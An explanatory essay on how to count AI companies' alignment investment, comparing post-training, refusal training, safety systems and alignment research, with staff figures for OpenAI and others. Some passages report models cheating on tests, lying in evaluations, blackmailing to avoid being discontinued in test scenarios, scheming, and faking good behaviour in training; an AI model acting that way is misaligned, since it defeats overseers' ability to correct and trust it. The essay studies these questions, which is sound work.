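# Whether post-training and safety-systems work should count as alignment investment

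## What post-training, safety and alignment teams do, and why the count is disputed

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text from a very large sample of human writing. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn these models into products and employ many people to shape how the products behave. Some train a model to be helpful and clear. Others teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or catch customers who abuse it. A smaller number study how to keep systems more capable than today's doing what people intend. Companies have at various times used "safety" and "alignment" for nearly all of this work. People disagree about how much of it should count as investment in alignment, and the choice can change the reported size of a company's effort more than tenfold.

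### From text predictor to assistant

A model trained only to predict text has absorbed a lot of information but makes a poor assistant. If you ask it a question, it may respond with a list of similar questions, because a page that starts with a question might continue that way. Post-training is all the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a paper on one post-training method, lists the common approaches as training on curated examples and reinforcement learning from human or automated feedback.

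The classic example is InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly.

The researchers first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and others from the contractors themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

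The researchers next trained a preference model, which they called a reward model. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and rankings on 33,000 prompts were used to train the model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

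The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to another set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest amount of human judgment can guide a large amount of training.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a small group of paid contractors, not to human values in general. The contractors followed instructions that the researchers wrote,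 and the prompts came largely from customers.

Post-training has since spread well beyond this. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the preference model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code to see if it works. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training on checkable answers is now the preferred way to draw out a model's reasoning. Developers can use it to make a model much better at algebra without trying to change its honesty or manners.

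A separate term, behaviour training, is useful for the part of post-training that shapes a model's helpfulness, tone, honesty and refusals. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* describes a team that does this kind of work on ChatGPT's default character. In practice, one team often trains both skills and behaviour. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a group that works on coding and computer use as well as on factuality, instruction following and "taste".

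### What refusal training adds

InstructGPT usually did what the user asked, even when the result could do harm. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They left refusals to later work and noted the difficulty that whether an answer is harmful depends on the setting. Someone building a filter for abusive messages, for example, may have good reason to want examples of abuse.

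Refusal training is behaviour training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can use the same methods as the rest of RLHF. Contractors write refusals as demonstrations, or rank a refusal above a compliant answer when the request is dangerous, and the model learns to refuse similar requests. The hard part is training the model enough that it won't help a poisoner, but not so much that it turns away a nurse who asks about overdoses. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* lists research topics that include enforcing detailed safety policies without losing helpfulness and withstanding people who try to trick the model.

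### What the other teams do all day

Safety-systems work means building guardrails and evaluations for deployed models, and the OpenAI team that does it is also called Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes the work as evaluations, safeguards, red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weak points) and release decisions. Much of this is ordinary engineering. The team's software engineers build OpenAI's tools for measuring risk and enforcing limits in products that millions of people use.

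Trust and safety staff detect and stop abuse of a product by its users, work that social media companies were doing long before chatbots. At Anthropic, engineers on the Safeguards team write software to find forbidden uses, and analysts review the cases it flags.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what people intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a role focused on risks from powerful future systems. One sample project is to train a model to get around the company's own safety techniques and measure how far it succeeds. Another has AI systems debate questions too hard for a person to settle alone, in the hope that the person can judge the debate. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes researchers who train models to "confess", or report honestly, after giving an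 answer, where that answer fell short. They also build tests for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and for scheming, where it covertly works toward ends its developers did not choose.

### One dangerous request

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the defences that would apply if a customer asked Claude how to make a nerve agent at home. Most of the work on these defences takes place before the customer types the request.

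Policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with Claude. They bring in outside specialists, such as terrorism experts, to try hard prompts on the model and look for gaps in the rules. They then discuss with the post-training staff how Claude should respond. If tests turn up bad answers, the trainers can change the reward model. Before release, evaluators test the model with clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Claude models grade the results, and people check the grading. For chemical weapons, Anthropic and its government and private partners also test how much real help the model could give an attacker.

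The trained model should refuse the request when it arrives, but the customer may have found a wording that gets past its training. Separate models called classifiers scan the conversation as it runs. When one detects a violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Enforcement staff can warn the customer or close the account. Threat-intelligence staff look for the same pattern elsewhere, including on hacker forums. Engineers pass patterns of abuse to the research teams, who use them to train later models to be more resistant.

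Models should engage with some sensitive requests rather than refuse them. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about harming themselves, so that it would not simply end the conversation.

Alignment researchers may have no part in handling the nerve-agent request. They are more likely to ask whether a much more capable model that refuses in every test would still refuse once it had worked out that nobody was testing it. Good classifiers and quick account closures may well stop this customer, but they do not show what such a model would do.

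### How "alignment" came to mean two things

The vocabulary doesn't follow these differences, largely because of RLHF, and this makes counting difficult. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Some of them worked on it because they expected that controlling advanced AI would require training it on people's judgments of what it did. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, which wanted to try alignment methods on a product with customers after years of theory and small experiments.

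The customers liked the result. The team had found a way to study alignment that also produced a language model people would pay for, and OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. From then on, "alignment" referred to both a research problem and a step in production.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) already contained both meanings. The company called RLHF "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models" and reported that fine-tuning InstructGPT had taken under 2 percent of GPT-3's pre-training compute. It also wrote that it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for the far more capable systems it hopes to build. RLHF depends on people's ability to tell good work from bad. Once a model does work that people cannot check, it may learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI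 still thought RLHF worth perfecting, because the more ambitious proposals it favoured build on that method.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to keep the two meanings apart in a footnote. They wrote that companies routinely tune models on human data, but to get good performance on their own use case rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That distinction is sensible, but it rests entirely on purpose, so two teams could follow the same three steps with the same software and only one of them would be doing alignment work. An outsider who wants to count alignment work can find out roughly what a team does, but will have much more trouble establishing why the company pays for it.

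Job postings also describe post-training as alignment work. In OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025), a post-training team presents its work on RLHF as progress in "model alignment". The role in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* involves RLHF "and other alignment methodologies", and the company describes its post-training as improving capabilities, alignment and safety together. An engineer in that job and a researcher who studies scheming can both honestly claim to work on alignment.

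Team names don't reliably show which work is alignment research either. The group described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* studies the dangers of future AGI, which is alignment research on any definition, but it belongs to Safety Systems. Anthropic's Alignment Science team includes people who work on defending models against attacks by users. In 2026 OpenAI also put its safety and research teams under a single executive, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models. The change also removed a visible division that outsiders could use when counting alignment investment.

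### Three ways to count, and who uses them

The narrow count includes only the people, computing power or money devoted to alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, gave a figure close to this when he told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, about 16 remained.

The company count includes everything a company labels safety, including safety systems, policy and misuse work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, described the company's safety groups during the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Verge reported the total from the courtroom under the headline *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is roughly twelve times Kokotajlo's figure, but the two figures are about two years apart, so the ratio reflects changes in staffing as well as the difference in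 definition.

The full post-training count is a hypothetical tally that treats all post-training as alignment effort. It was easier to defend in 2022, when the standard example of post-training was a model trained on demonstrations and preferences. Post-training now also teaches mathematics, coding and computer use.

These counts only partly overlap. An engineer who trains a model to write better code appears only in the full post-training count, while an analyst who closes abusive accounts appears only in the company count, since that job involves no training. The scheming researcher appears in the narrow and company counts. Most of the dispute is about people who do refusal training or work on a model's honesty. The full post-training count always includes them, the company count usually does, and the narrow count does only if their work qualifies as alignment research.

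The right count depends on what somebody wants to know. Journalists have mostly used staff figures as evidence of a company's priorities. Fortune reported Kokotajlo's numbers as a sign that OpenAI was turning toward products. Investors also care about safety staffing, because a safety failure can lose a company money and customers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered the departures of safety leaders and of sales and operations chiefs as the company prepared to go public. An investor worried about lawsuits over a chatbot's advice may well find the company's count more useful, since it includes the people who would prevent those lawsuits.

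Legislators can use such figures to judge whether companies are doing enough voluntarily. They need to be exact about what they ask for, because if a law required companies to report "safety staff" without defining the term, companies would probably count by their own definitions. Job seekers face the same ambiguity, since an advertisement that mentions alignment may be for work on future risks or on the next product release.

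Funders want to know what companies leave undone. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK's AI Security Institute created for researchers outside the large AI companies. OpenAI reasoned that companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theory and ideas that fit no company's plans. A funder who counted all post-training work as alignment might conclude that the field already had plenty of money and people. A funder who used the narrow count would see a much smaller field, where a few million pounds could make a noticeable difference.

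## Arguments for and against counting behaviour training as alignment work

Most of the people whose classification is in dispute do behaviour training, and their jobs differ a good deal. One person might tune a chatbot's tone so that it is friendly without gushing. Another does refusal training. A neighbouring team might do research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors, which researchers call scalable oversight. Anthropic's experiments with AI debate are an example. Nearly everyone would count the oversight researcher as doing alignment work, and many would hesitate over the person who tunes the tone. They give different reasons, though, which come down to four tests:

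- **Purpose:** why did the company do the work?
- **Additionality:** would a company that cared only about selling its product have done it anyway?
- **Transfer:** does the work help with more capable systems?
- **Balance:** does it raise safety more than it raises capability?

### The case for counting it

Developers try to set a model's values during behaviour training. A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate honest people and liars equally well, and later training largely determines which it imitates with customers. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) explains how the company does this. Researchers list traits, such as curiosity and a willingness to tell people things they may not want to hear. Claude generates messages that would bring out a trait, writes several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. The rankings train a preference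 model, as in RLHF, but they come from Claude rather than contractors. Researchers still check closely how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

Anthropic accepted that giving a model good dispositions could easily look like a product feature. It argued that this work is close to the heart of alignment, because a model's dispositions affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations. The company has since written *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values it wants Claude to have, and it aims to keep all its other training consistent with that document. If future systems are developed from today's, decisions about whether Claude flatters its users may matter for those systems too. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who is very worried about future models, supports part of this argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which lists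 "robust character training" among the things that the hard version of the problem will require. A long and complicated training process will probably push a model in some bad directions, and a firmly established good character would leave more room for error.

Another argument is that alignment methods have to be tried on real products. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in 2023 by arguing that it is hard to make progress on the difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. In his view, researchers can predict that RLHF will eventually fail in some way, but they learn more by building the system and studying it. He also noted, as OpenAI had in 2022, that more ambitious proposals build on RLHF. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, has made a similar argument about AI products in general. Safe self-driving cars would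 require better ways to detect and handle unusual situations, and good recommender systems would have to separate what people want from what they seem to want. Both advances would also be useful when the stakes are higher.

OpenAI's version of the argument is called iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. That view called for treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

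OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that gives this some support. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole runs of the model's work, and then restored limited access. This is decent evidence for trying models on real work, but the failures came up inside the company, so the incident doesn't show that customers needed to have the model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already complained that the 2025 statement tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

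Supporters of a broad count also argue that separating safety from product work can weaken both. OpenAI has written that responsible development requires safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". For the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI described safety as work that had always happened across the company. If a separate safety team finds that a model deceives its users, for example, it needs the people who train the model to change the training, and they may already have moved on to the next model. Trainers who never talk to safety staff can also introduce a fault without knowing that anyone would object.

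Experience with other technologies also supports counting this work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible. Nathan Lambert argues in *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (Interconnects, 2024) that making ChatGPT safer has more impact than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. If these arguments are right, a narrow count could be badly misleading, because a company that moved its alignment researchers into product teams might appear to have cut its alignment effort when it had strengthened it.

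This argument is a good one about how to organise the work but a weaker one about how to count it. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo compares alignment research with cybersecurity. He writes that in an ideal world most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, highly secure systems take different skills and typically don't get built unless security is some team's main priority. A company could seat its safety staff among its product engineers and still report how many safety staff it had. Reporting would get harder if OpenAI achieved one of its research aims, optimising safety and capability "under a unified objective", because the same training run would then serve both.

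### Why the company did it, and whether the market would have paid

If Anthropic's account is sincere, its character training passes the purpose test. Many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to, but the company wrote that this wasn't the core goal. It also wrote that successful alignment work will make models more valuable to people. If so, a company will often have both safety and commercial reasons to do the same work. Refusal training is similar, since a refusal that protects a possible victim may also spare the company a lawsuit. Oversight research seems less commercially motivated, because much of it concerns models that don't exist yet.

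A team with good intentions could also pass the purpose test while making things worse. An example would be a team that believes its own motives are the purest and concludes that it must race to build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss such teams, and doubt that racing reduces risk more than putting the same resources into safety research would.

The additionality test depends less on intent. A company that cared only about sales would certainly tune its chatbot's tone, because customers notice it. It would also train the model to refuse many requests, since few businesses want to offer their customers a chatbot that gives instructions for poisoning someone. Counting all this as alignment investment would wrongly credit the company with giving up profit for alignment. This is probably the most serious objection to using a broad staff count to judge a company's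 priorities.

The market doesn't demand every kind of refusal equally, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasons why a problem might be neglected, such as rare but highly consequential events, harm that spreads widely across society, or dangers far in the future. Rudeness to customers has none of these features, while helping someone make a nerve agent has at least the first two. A purely commercial company would probably do some work to prevent that help, but less than the rest of the world would like. Only work beyond what the company would do for commercial reasons passes the test. Part of the tone specialist's job could also pass, because if flattery keeps people subscribed, training a model not to flatter may cost the company money.

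Work can also stop being additional. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so people who worked on RLHF for the sake of alignment were doing work others had largely neglected. By 2023 he thought it increasingly certain that companies would have adopted it anyway. Oversight research may also stop being additional. Ngo expects it to become important for producing good training data once people can no longer label a model's outputs correctly without help. He points to a finding that AI critics caught hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". A count that relied on additionality would therefore need regular revision, because research could stop qualifying once it became useful enough that companies would do it anyway.

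### Whether it helps with more capable systems

The objection to behaviour training that alignment researchers take most seriously is that it targets observable behaviour. Two researchers at Anthropic have written some of the clearest recent essays on this, and they agree on more than the essays' titles suggest.

Jan Leike gives the hopeful account in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was getting nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying in evaluations, and most of them would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated auditing, where one model tries to get another to misbehave and a separate model judges the result. By this measure, successive Claude models became much better behaved between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions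 to the training data reduced one class of misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, to essentially zero. Leike considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise tests, and judged that this had some effect on Claude's results but a minor one compared with the real progress.

He still calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem, because many current methods depend on researchers being able to understand what a model produces. He hopes people won't have to solve it directly. Instead, he thinks they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He expects that they will still be able to check the work of a model at that level. If the plan succeeds, today's behaviour training will have helped align superintelligence by making the research model trustworthy.

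Hubinger also considers current models "pretty well aligned", and he thinks handing over alignment research to AI is a very good plan. But he regards the failures found so far as the easy version of the problem. When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can change the training and check whether the change worked. Misaligned models have mostly written out their bad reasoning where researchers could read it. He worries more about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because that training rewards gathering money and influence. A model that acquired goals of its own this way might behave well in training to keep them, and its trainers would see nothing to correct. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20 to 25 percent. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning route to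 such a problem, and thought companies had not yet done enough of it to find out whether the problem would arise.

OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model in 2026 shows that evaluations can miss new kinds of failure when models start working for longer, though it isn't evidence that the model had hidden goals. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also funds outside researchers partly because today's main methods may not scale as it expects.

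In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the pseudonymous writer plex argues that making Claude friendly and making it safe to build a superintelligence are different problems, and that companies drift toward the first because it is profitable, easier to measure and closer to their existing skills. Ordinary experiments also rely on the subject not trying to fool the experimenter. One reader asked for evidence that current methods would fail to carry over to superintelligence, and suggested that each new model might hold its values more deeply than the last. Another asked for evidence that the methods would succeed, and argued that companies should have to prove safety before they push ahead. Someone else pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to object to some instructions as well as to follow them, so "product alignment" doesn't fully describe what the company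 is attempting.

A pleasant manner probably has little bearing on how a superintelligence would behave, but a habit of honesty might matter a lot. Refusal training has the limit that Hubinger describes, because trainers must recognise a request or plan as dangerous before they can teach a model to refuse it. Oversight research is meant for cases where they can't recognise the danger, but its results so far are modest. Leike reports that Anthropic's oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and didn't make much progress. Oversight research may not yet count as alignment work if transfer means demonstrated results, but if good prospects are enough, a great deal of work will count, because most researchers can describe some way their project might help later.

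### Whether it raises safety more than capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika developed the balance test to deal with safety research that backfires. A method that raises a model's score on some measure of safety might improve safety alone, or it might make the model smarter in general and raise the score as a side effect. They call the increase in general ability a capabilities externality. A smarter model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and favour work that improves safety relative to capability.

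They use RLHF as an example of what can go wrong. Training a model on users' preferences can amount to making it more intelligent, since users prefer smarter models. Work on truthfulness has a similar problem. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better judging how sure it should be, or by being more honest about what it believes. The first is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on the other two.

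Two years later, a group that included both of them tested the idea in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They combined the results of each model in a set of chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether models with high capability scores also ranked high on common alignment tests. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two anonymous answers. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The alignment tests therefore behaved much like additional capability tests, and a company could have improved its scores on them by training a larger model.

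The results come from old models, and they compare whole models rather than training methods. A larger model tends to do well on both kinds of test however its behaviour was trained, so the correlation doesn't show what that training contributed. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to full-size GPT-3, which suggests that training can satisfy people's preferences without adding much raw ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also mostly measure helpfulness. The study by Ren and colleagues is a good reason to distrust preference scores as evidence of safety, but a much weaker reason to dismiss refusal training.

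Behaviour training could also raise capability indirectly, by making AI more profitable and attracting more investment. In 2023, Christiano thought RLHF was not very important to profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had probably caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded largely because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realised how good the underlying models already were.

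The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably agree with that, and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. The critic still thought the money would do more harm than that, because much of it would go directly toward AGI. These are all guesses, and an argument about balance can depend heavily on the size of an effect that nobody has measured.

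Christiano wanted each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he rejected the vague association of progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. He was keen on work on rare failures with high stakes, tasks whose results people can't easily judge, and models with knowledge that doesn't show in their answers. *AI alignment topics*, his call for funding proposals, required the work to advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general.

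Refusal training does rather well on this test. Teaching a model to decline dangerous requests does little to make it smarter, and may make it less useful to some customers. It can have other drawbacks, and Casper quotes Christiano's worry that people frustrated by "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" could turn against alignment. Oversight research may do worse than its reputation suggests. If better supervision produces better training data, it will help developers build more capable models, and Ngo lists oversight research alongside RLHF as work that advances both alignment and capabilities.

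### The view that none of it counts

Some critics think no company's current safety work addresses the real danger, whichever jobs count as alignment work. plex estimates that the number of people worldwide working on what look like the central problems is in the mid tens. Others argue that the world would be slightly safer if AI companies had no safety teams. They believe these teams do nothing to prevent human extinction, and that without them it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the companies down.

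How plausible this is depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Ngo observes that people who think the problem is harder consider more of the existing research useless or harmful, and gives Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as an example. Hubinger uses the researcher Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment might be as easy as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or as hard as settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science. He thinks the evidence so far has not ruled out the Apollo level of difficulty, and is somewhat sceptical that the problem is harder than that. Someone who expected the hardest case might reasonably give all three jobs a score of zero.

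That score would be a forecast of whether the work will succeed, not a measure of investment. A company that paid a thousand people to work on the problem with a hopeless method would still have spent the money, and anyone studying its priorities would want to know that. The critics' view matters more to donors and legislators, who have to decide whether company effort can replace independent research or regulation.

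### Where the tests disagree

The table gives rough judgments for the three jobs. Each could change with the details of a particular project.

| Test | Tuning tone | Refusal training | Supervising stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Usually commercial, sometimes about character | Mixed | Usually alignment |
| Additionality | Low, except where it costs engagement | Low for everyday harms, higher for rare catastrophes | High now, likely to fall |
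| Transfer | Low for manners, possibly high for honesty | Uncertain | Intended, but largely unproven |
| Balance | Little effect on either side | Good | Uncertain |

People who correctly understand what the teams do can still rank refusal training and oversight research differently. Someone who cares most about future systems will put oversight research well ahead, while someone who cares most about avoiding extra capability might prefer refusal training.

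Additionality and balance can also conflict within a single project. One of Christiano's critics argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved little, and if they wouldn't have, those researchers are responsible for whatever acceleration it caused. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma is too simple. But his answer makes counting harder, because the same fact about what other people would have done can increase both the credit and the blame.

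### Partial credit

One compromise is to count a fraction of each kind of work as alignment investment. Ngo offers a basis for this by placing research on a spectrum from capabilities to alignment. He sorts research by whether it concerns a model's average or worst-case behaviour, and by whether its goal is to make a system work, to understand its behaviour, or to understand the thinking behind that behaviour. Making models bigger is at the capabilities end, and the mathematical theory of ideal agents is at the alignment end. RLHF and scalable oversight are in between, with scalable oversight somewhat nearer to alignment.

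Ngo admits that these placements are subjective. He also thinks most machine-learning research belongs at neither end, because it improves performance on narrow tasks in ways that are unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research, and argues that it makes some published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. Some tone tuning could also fall into this category, and so count as neither alignment nor capabilities work.

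The trouble starts when someone has to choose the fractions. Imagine a company with 20 oversight researchers, 100 refusal trainers and 80 people who tune tone. Counting only the oversight researchers gives 20, and counting everyone gives 200. An analyst who cared about additionality might give full credit for oversight, 10 percent for refusals and nothing for tone, for a total of 30. An analyst who cared about balance might give 50 percent for oversight, 80 percent for refusals and 10 percent for tone:

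0.5 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98

These invented weights shrink the gap from tenfold to just over threefold. A gap remains because the analysts still disagree about which test matters. A company could also choose the weights it liked best and publish a total that looked more rigorous than a plain headcount.

Fractions work much better for recording how people divide their time than for weighting how much their work counts as alignment. If an engineer spends two days a week training a model to be honest and three training it to write code, the honesty work is 0.4 FTE. A company can establish that from its own records, but outsiders will want to judge for themselves how much weight honesty work should get. Publishing the hours or FTE for each kind of work, with a description of what people do, would therefore be more useful than publishing a single weighted total.

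Readers could then apply the test that fits their question. Additionality seems the best of the four for judging how much a company prioritises safety, because it identifies spending that the company takes on without customers demanding it. By that standard, most tone tuning and everyday refusal training should stay out of the total, while work on rare catastrophic misuse deserves some credit and oversight research deserves most of it, at least for now. A donor choosing what to fund would also need to ask about transfer, since work can be neglected because it doesn't help.

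## Staff counts and why they differ more than tenfold

AI companies rarely say how many people do each kind of safety work, so the public debate relies on rougher figures. For OpenAI alone, these figures range from 15 people to about 200.

Two of the four best-known figures come from people with inside knowledge. Goldman's Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers on the shrinking of OpenAI's AGI safety staff. Zico Kolter gave a total for all of OpenAI's safety groups when he testified in May 2026. The other two figures come from outsiders. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the AI safety field since 2022, compiled lists of organisations and their staff for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, estimated the safety staff of four companies for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's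 summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her numbers.

| Who counted | Date | Whom they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30, down to about 16 |
| McAleese | September 2025 | FTEs in technical AI safety worldwide | About 600, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI |
| Olson | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 of more than 11,000 employees (3.4 percent) |
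| Kolter | May 2026 | People in all of OpenAI's safety groups | About 200 |

### McAleese's count of the field

McAleese looked for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" of each organisation's staff count. His technical list has 70 entries, from one-person projects to the UK's AI Security Institute, which he put at 50 FTEs. A second list, for governance, policy and advocacy, adds about 500 FTEs.

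For the large AI companies, one of his approaches was to read their research agendas and publications and estimate how many people produced them. He included teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. This is slightly wider than a narrow count because his categories also include work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. His method would probably miss most people who do refusal training for a product, since they may publish little.

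Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One was surprised that McAleese had found so few people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese replied that he could be undercounting staff at companies that had grown so fast. He also acknowledged that a company might have many people who work on safety only some of the time, whose hours could add up to many full-time equivalents.

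These errors matter much more for comparing companies than for estimating the field's total size. If DeepMind had 40 people, McAleese's world total would rise by less than 2 percent, but his figure for DeepMind would rise by a third and equal Anthropic's.

In August 2024, DeepMind's AGI safety team described its research and how fast it had grown, but gave no headcount. It said a neighbouring team handled safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. An estimate based on the AGI safety team's research would therefore leave out the people doing that training, while a company count would normally include them.

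Another reader argued that McAleese had measured the number of people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do similar research without using the label, and the reader suspected that a search of Chinese research institutes would find more. McAleese agreed that he was using his count as a proxy for the number of people doing such research. Other mistakes made the count too high. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese counted as 25 non-technical FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI. The first version of the technical list also included one organisation twice.

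McAleese calculated that technical safety staff had grown by 21 percent a year. One reader compared this with growth of perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year in the rest of AI research. But McAleese assumed that each organisation had been its present size in every year since it was founded. His model therefore includes 30 safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. When readers said his totals for 2015 and 2016 looked too high, McAleese replied that this assumption was one reason.

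It also means that all the growth in his curve comes from new organisations. He counts 15 people at OpenAI in 2016, 2023 and 2025, so the curve would look the same whether the company had doubled its safety team or halved it. The 21 percent figure is reasonable evidence that people have been founding more safety organisations, but it doesn't measure whether the big companies' safety teams have kept pace with the rest of their staff.

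### Kokotajlo's count of who was left

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, counted colleagues by what they worked on, which is very hard to do from outside. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, but he told Goldman that some of its remaining members had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He still counted about 16 people, although a count based on membership of the Superalignment team would have dropped to zero.

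He had been gone for four months by then, so he must have relied partly on what others told him, and he was already a public critic of the company. But the drop from 30 to 16 implies about 14 departures, and Goldman names ten people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman and the two heads of Superalignment, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In the statement Goldman quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record, without addressing the numbers. The decline was probably real, even if the figures are approximate.

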